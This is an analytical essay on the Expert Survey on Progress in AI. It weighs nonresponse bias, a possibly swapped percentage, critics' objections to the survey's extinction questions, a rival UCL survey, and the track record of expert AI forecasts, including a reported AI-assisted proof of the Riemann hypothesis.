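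The 71% is also hard to reconcile with the survey's total. About 1,020 respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 10%. If the table is right, some 790 of them had thought a lot and another 210 had thought little. Only about 20 of the roughly 970 people in between, or 2%, would then have given a probability that high.

The most likely explanation is that someone swapped the two percentages. The medians make sense if 41% is the figure for extremely bad outcomes and 71% the figure for extremely good ones. About 37% of the middle group would then have given extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, which falls between the 34% of those who had thought little and the 41% of those who had thought a lot. The January 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues has the same numbers, so the error, if it is one, went uncorrected for almost two years and through a journal's review.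 The public data should show whether the percentages were swapped.

If people who had thought a lot were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, adjusting for that would lower the share giving at least 10% from 38% to 29% using the printed 71%, but only to 37% using 41%. The probable correction to 41% therefore makes this kind of selection less of a concern, but it also undercuts the paper's statement that people who had thought more about the risks were substantially more worried about extremely bad outcomes. On the separate extinction questions they were somewhat more worried, with a median of 9% against 5%.

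### Reasons for not replying

A few people have explained why they didn't take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them took the existential-risk point of view for granted. The check on less thoughtful respondents can't detect the absence of informed sceptics like him. Another critic, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey and later regretted it.

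Margaret Mitchell did not answer because she generally ignores e-mails from strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspects that junior people, who get less e-mail, are more likely to answer, and the low response rate among highly cited authors suggests she is right. This kind of nonresponse biases the results only if busy people also think differently about AI.

In 2024 AI Impacts added a link to its invitation that let people say why they were not taking part. Of the tens of thousands who received it, 12 responded. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they feared such research would help campaigns to slow AI down and would draw attention away from systemic problems towards more distant risks. People with such objections are probably less worried about extinction than most, so their answers would have tended to lower the survey's risk figures.

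AI Impacts infers from this that objections might account for something like 10% of nonrespondents, though it thinks this unlikely, and that the effect would be small anyway. Even if 10% of nonrespondents were objectors who would all have answered below 5%, and the rest were like the respondents, 53% of everyone contacted would still give at least 5%. Objectors would have to make up about 16% of nonrespondents, some 2,500 people, to pull the median below 5%. Two out of twelve is 17%, but a dozen volunteers can't establish whether the real figure is 2% or 40%.

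A better test would be to persuade more of the reluctant people to answer. Lilly proposed inviting a random 4,000 researchers and offering them $100 each, which would cost about $120,000 if 30% replied. Grace responded that the team had tried $100 the year before and that, if anything, it had lowered the response rate. Lilly found that hard to believe, and Grace gave no figures. AI Impacts has since said that paying some respondents much more would be one way to estimate the bias. A cheaper check would be to compare people who replied to the first e-mail with those who needed several reminders, because late repliers are probably more like the people who never replied. The published paper does not include this comparison.

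## Objections to what the survey asked, and the replies

Much of the public criticism of ESPAI concerns its questions. Thomas Dietterich complained that respondents had to assume for some questions that HLMI will eventually exist, which not every AI researcher accepts. He told Scientific American that almost any answer to such a question could support alarming conclusions.

### Assuming that HLMI will exist

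The question on overall impact does begin by asking people to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist". It therefore asks for a conditional probability, which is only one part of the chance of a disaster:

P(HLMI arrives and is extremely bad) = P(HLMI arrives) × P(extremely bad, if HLMI arrives)

Suppose a researcher sees a 20% chance that anyone will ever build HLMI, and a 10% chance that it would be extremely bad if they did. She answers 10%, although she thinks the overall chance of that outcome is 2%. The question measures what people think HLMI would do if it were built, whether or not they expect it to be, so the answers can't show how likely they think those effects are.

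Many researchers do have doubts. When O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser term for human-level AI, is inevitable, 51% agreed and 24% disagreed. (Someone can deny that AGI is inevitable and still think it likely.)

Unlike the impact question, the three extinction questions in ESPAI don't assume HLMI. If that assumption had inflated the answers, the extinction questions should have produced lower numbers, but their means were higher. Some respondents may still have had HLMI in mind, since these questions came at the end of the survey. Even so, Dietterich's objection to the assumption is mainly a reason not to quote answers to the impact question as a plain forecast. It does little to weaken the 5% median from the extinction questions.

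His remark that almost any result would sound alarming is overstated. Respondents could enter zero, and Grace and colleagues report that 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones.

### Extinction without a mechanism

Tim van Erven objected that the survey invited speculation about extinction without saying how or when it would happen, or what the AI could do. He called such vague notions a "smokescreen" that distracts from more urgent problems.

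One of the three extinction questions does name a cause, loss of control, and another sets a limit of 100 years. Neither wording lowered the median. A general question is also defensible because it lets respondents count every route to disaster they can imagine. Van Erven is right, though, that the resulting number is of little practical use, because a regulator can't learn what to prevent from a median answer of 5%.

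Other parts of the questionnaire do describe mechanisms. A random half of respondents (1,345 people) rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. These are the five that most often received "substantial" or "extreme" concern:

| Scenario | "Substantial" or "extreme" concern |
|---|---|
| Spread of false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| Manipulation of large-scale public opinion | 79% |
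| Dangerous groups making powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers controlling their populations | 73% |
| Worsening economic inequality | 71% |

The list also includes a powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were set wrongly. This ranks only seventh of the eleven by the share of respondents who chose "extreme concern". The survey therefore covered the harms that van Erven considers more urgent, and several of them ranked above an AI catastrophe, though most of the headlines left this out.

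Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario can deserve concern because it is likely, because it would be terrible, or both, and that the ratings don't show which. The rating questions describe mechanisms but don't ask how probable they are. The survey asks for probabilities elsewhere, in questions that include hardly any detail about mechanism.

Katja Grace replied in Scientific American that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should cover the question. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she adds that half of the respondents saw the list of everyday harms before the first mention of extinction. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that the survey is concerned only with existential risk. The paper doesn't report a comparison of the two halves' answers on overall impact. Because the list was assigned at random,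 that comparison would show whether thinking about misinformation and inequality first made people more or less worried about extreme outcomes.

Grace concedes that the phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers more than extinction, and says there is some evidence that literal extinction was only a small part of what respondents had in mind. Some of them wrote in other disasters. It is therefore wrong to report the 5% as the chance that AI "wipes out humanity", and the shorthand "risk of extinction" can also mislead.

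### Funders and affiliations

Scientific American reported that some researchers suspected the funders of influencing the questions. AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy, Effective Altruism Funds and other backers of the effective altruism movement.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher and journalist, had made this criticism at length about the 2022 edition, in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. She noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute handled AI Impacts' finances, and that the FTX Future Fund had promised up to $250,000 for a rerun of the 2016 survey before its backer, the crypto company FTX, went bankrupt. She also quoted Grace's view that AI "seems decently likely to literally destroy humanity", and compared the team to an anti-vaccine activist studying vaccine safety.

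Some of her other complaints no longer apply. Only 149 and 162 people answered the two extinction questions in 2022, and she objected that the phrase "half of all AI researchers" rested on 81 people. The groups were small, but they were random subsets of respondents, and the margin of error for 162 people is about 8 percentage points. In 2023 four times as many people answered the question about losing control, and about half of them again gave at least 10%. She also complained that the extinction questions had no time limit and that no peer-reviewed journal had published the results. The 2023 survey added the version with a 100-year limit, and the journal paper of October 2025 covers both years.

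Grace argues in the FAQ that the team has little reason to please its funders, because money for this kind of work has been easy to find. Much of that money goes to respondents, to reduce nonresponse bias. She finds it implausible that anyone would spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to bias the survey for the donors.

This is a good answer to the suspicion that the team bends its results for money, but not to the more plausible worry that people who already consider extinction a serious possibility design the surveys about it, with money from funders who agree with them. That could affect which questions get asked even if everyone is honest. Grace partly accepts the point. She told Scientific American that a complaint about the team being effective altruists is "probably hard to head off", though she added that she has written a well-regarded case against expecting AI to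 cause extinction and that opinions at AI Impacts vary more than people think.

The organisers' outlook probably affects the choice of topics more than the answers. The wording and the anonymised data are public, and the paper includes results that would not help a campaign to slow AI down. Of 671 respondents, 55% said people's concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research. In a question about which speed of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, 39% chose faster than now and 35% chose slower.

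### A survey that asked about worries

A team at University College London (UCL), publicly funded by UK Research and Innovation, asked AI researchers a different set of questions. It published a first report, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), followed by a paper in 2026. In the paper, O'Donovan and colleagues write that ESPAI's framing undermines the value of its findings. In their view, the framing treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and asking for probabilities hides how diverse and uncertain researchers' opinions are.

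The second half of this criticism is hard to accept, because a probability is a way of stating uncertainty, and Grace and colleagues show hundreds of individual answers, which range from extreme optimism to extreme pessimism. The criticism is fairer when applied to the published medians, which don't show that range. Respondents who are asked about extinction also have no chance to say that another problem matters more.

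The UCL team started from 43,325 papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, in categories covering AI, machine learning, computer vision and language. These papers had 165,226 authors, and the team invited a random sample of 99,516 of them in June 2024. It sent two reminders, paid nobody and kept the survey open for a month. Its analysis uses 4,260 responses.

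One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers by hand, giving each up to three codes. Existential risk appeared in 3.4% of the answers, much less often than malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

The 3% for existential risk depends on how finely the team divided the answers. The team counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Together with existential risk, these come to at most 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. Karanam, who did most of the coding, agrees in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story". But merging categories would also raise the shares for other concerns. Nearly a quarter of answers mentioned some form of misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

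The 3% doesn't contradict ESPAI's 5%, because the 3% is the share of researchers who named extinction as their main worry, while the 5% is the probability that respondents gave to extinction. If 100 researchers all saw a 5% chance of extinction and thought it nearly certain that AI would spread misinformation, 97 of them could name misinformation as their main worry and three could name extinction, and both figures would be correct. ESPAI's results are consistent with this explanation, since misinformation also topped its respondents' list of concerns.

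A critic could answer that anyone who really believed there was a 5% chance of extinction would worry about it more than anything else. The UCL result partly supports this, since it suggests that the 5% is not a conviction that preoccupies most researchers. But people also tend to worry about what is close and familiar, and they may rank an event low on a list of worries without thinking it impossible. Neither survey asked the same people both questions. The UCL paper goes beyond its evidence when it recommends that policymakers work on present risks "rather than speculating on future potential risks", because its survey didn't ask respondents how likely or how severe they thought those risks were.

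Grace, for her part, criticised the UCL survey for a response rate of 4%, against 15% for ESPAI. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. Both UCL figures are correct, but they count different things:

| Who counts | ESPAI, working addresses | ESPAI, all addresses | UCL, all invitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened or started the survey | 17.7% | 16.3% | 7.6% |
| Answered at least one question | 15.0% | 13.8% | Not reported |
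| Finished | 14.4% | 13.2% | 5.3% |
| Finished and gave consent (the answers analysed) | – | – | 4.3% |

Grace compared a generous count for her own survey with the strictest one for UCL's. The UCL paper also doesn't report whether any of its 99,516 invitations bounced, so the fairest comparison uses every address e-mailed. Of those, 13.2% finished ESPAI and 5.3% finished the UCL survey. This gap is smaller than the one Grace gives but still large, and ESPAI's $50 payment and extra reminders probably explain much of it.

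The 2026 paper describes how UCL selected researchers, which mostly answers her complaint that the selection was not transparent. But O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer, and they report no comparison with nonrespondents. Nonresponse is at least as strong a reason to doubt UCL's 3% as it is to doubt ESPAI's 5%.

### What the guesses are worth

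Dietterich's broadest objection is that most respondents do no careful risk analysis and that the survey doesn't ask them to justify their answers. He is surely right, given that the median respondent took about 16 minutes to finish the questionnaire. Many researchers also don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that only 21% of 111 surveyed AI experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to acquire resources and power. The experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned, so unfamiliarity with the arguments doesn't seem to make people worry. But people who are already worried may read more about the subject.

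Grace and colleagues concede that their experts don't appear to be accurate forecasters across the range of questions. Respondents disagree so widely that few of them can be close to the truth, and small changes in wording shift even the combined answers. The researchers note that averages of many rough guesses can still be accurate. Averaging works when individual errors cancel out, but errors caused by the wording push everyone in the same direction.

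The survey's organizers give two main reasons for asking for forecasts anyway. People had often claimed that nobody working in AI worries about existential risk, and even poor forecasts can show that this is false. Grace also argues that every AI policy rests on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. The first argument is very strong because it depends only on researchers honestly reporting what they think, while the second depends on their having some forecasting skill. Grace recommends using the numbers as a reason for more careful analysis, which is close to what Dietterich wants.

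Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University, quoted by OODA Loop, says that surveys of this kind have a poor record and cites a 2012 study in which experts were no better than the public at predicting AI. ESPAI's first edition has a somewhat better record. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked 32 tasks about six and a half years after that survey. The forecasts implied that about nine would be feasible by then, and he judged that ten were.

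He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the task became feasible, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. The experts scored 0.19, which rose to 0.21 when he changed his mind about two tasks. If they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, they would have scored 0.27 on his original judgments.

The experts got the overall pace about right but were less good at predicting which tasks would come first. Someone who knew in advance that ten of the 32 tasks would be achieved, and gave every task the same 31% chance, would have matched the experts' score of 0.21. Levermore's rounding makes the experts look a little worse than they were. Accuracy over six years is also only weak evidence of how accurate forecasts for 2047 will be.

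One task in the 2023 survey was to take a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solve one "without more input from humans". Grace and colleagues put this about 20 years after AI writes a bestselling novel, and IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) gives about seven years for the novel. The 50% date for the mathematics task is therefore around 2050, slightly later than the date for HLMI. Taken together, the forecasts imply that machines will be able to do every task before they can do this one.

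On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, although he says Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

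Because of that guidance, the proof doesn't strictly meet the milestone. But the survey counts a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could manage it within a year if it chose to. After this proof, a date around 2050 looks far too late. On a simple exponential curve that reaches 50% after 27 years, the probability after three years is only about 7%.

A looser question would already have a clear answer. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes an expert panel that estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The top quartile of experts put it at 81% and the bottom quartile at 30%. The Riemann proof answered that question 14 years before the deadline.

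One task out of 39, picked because of a famous result, can't show that the 2023 forecasts were too late in general. Still, AI researchers do seem to keep moving their dates earlier. The results of the 2024 edition are out, and the full title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* ends with "sooner than we thought". Scoring the 2023 forecasts properly would require judging all 39 tasks, and half of the respondents gave no probability for any date before 2033.
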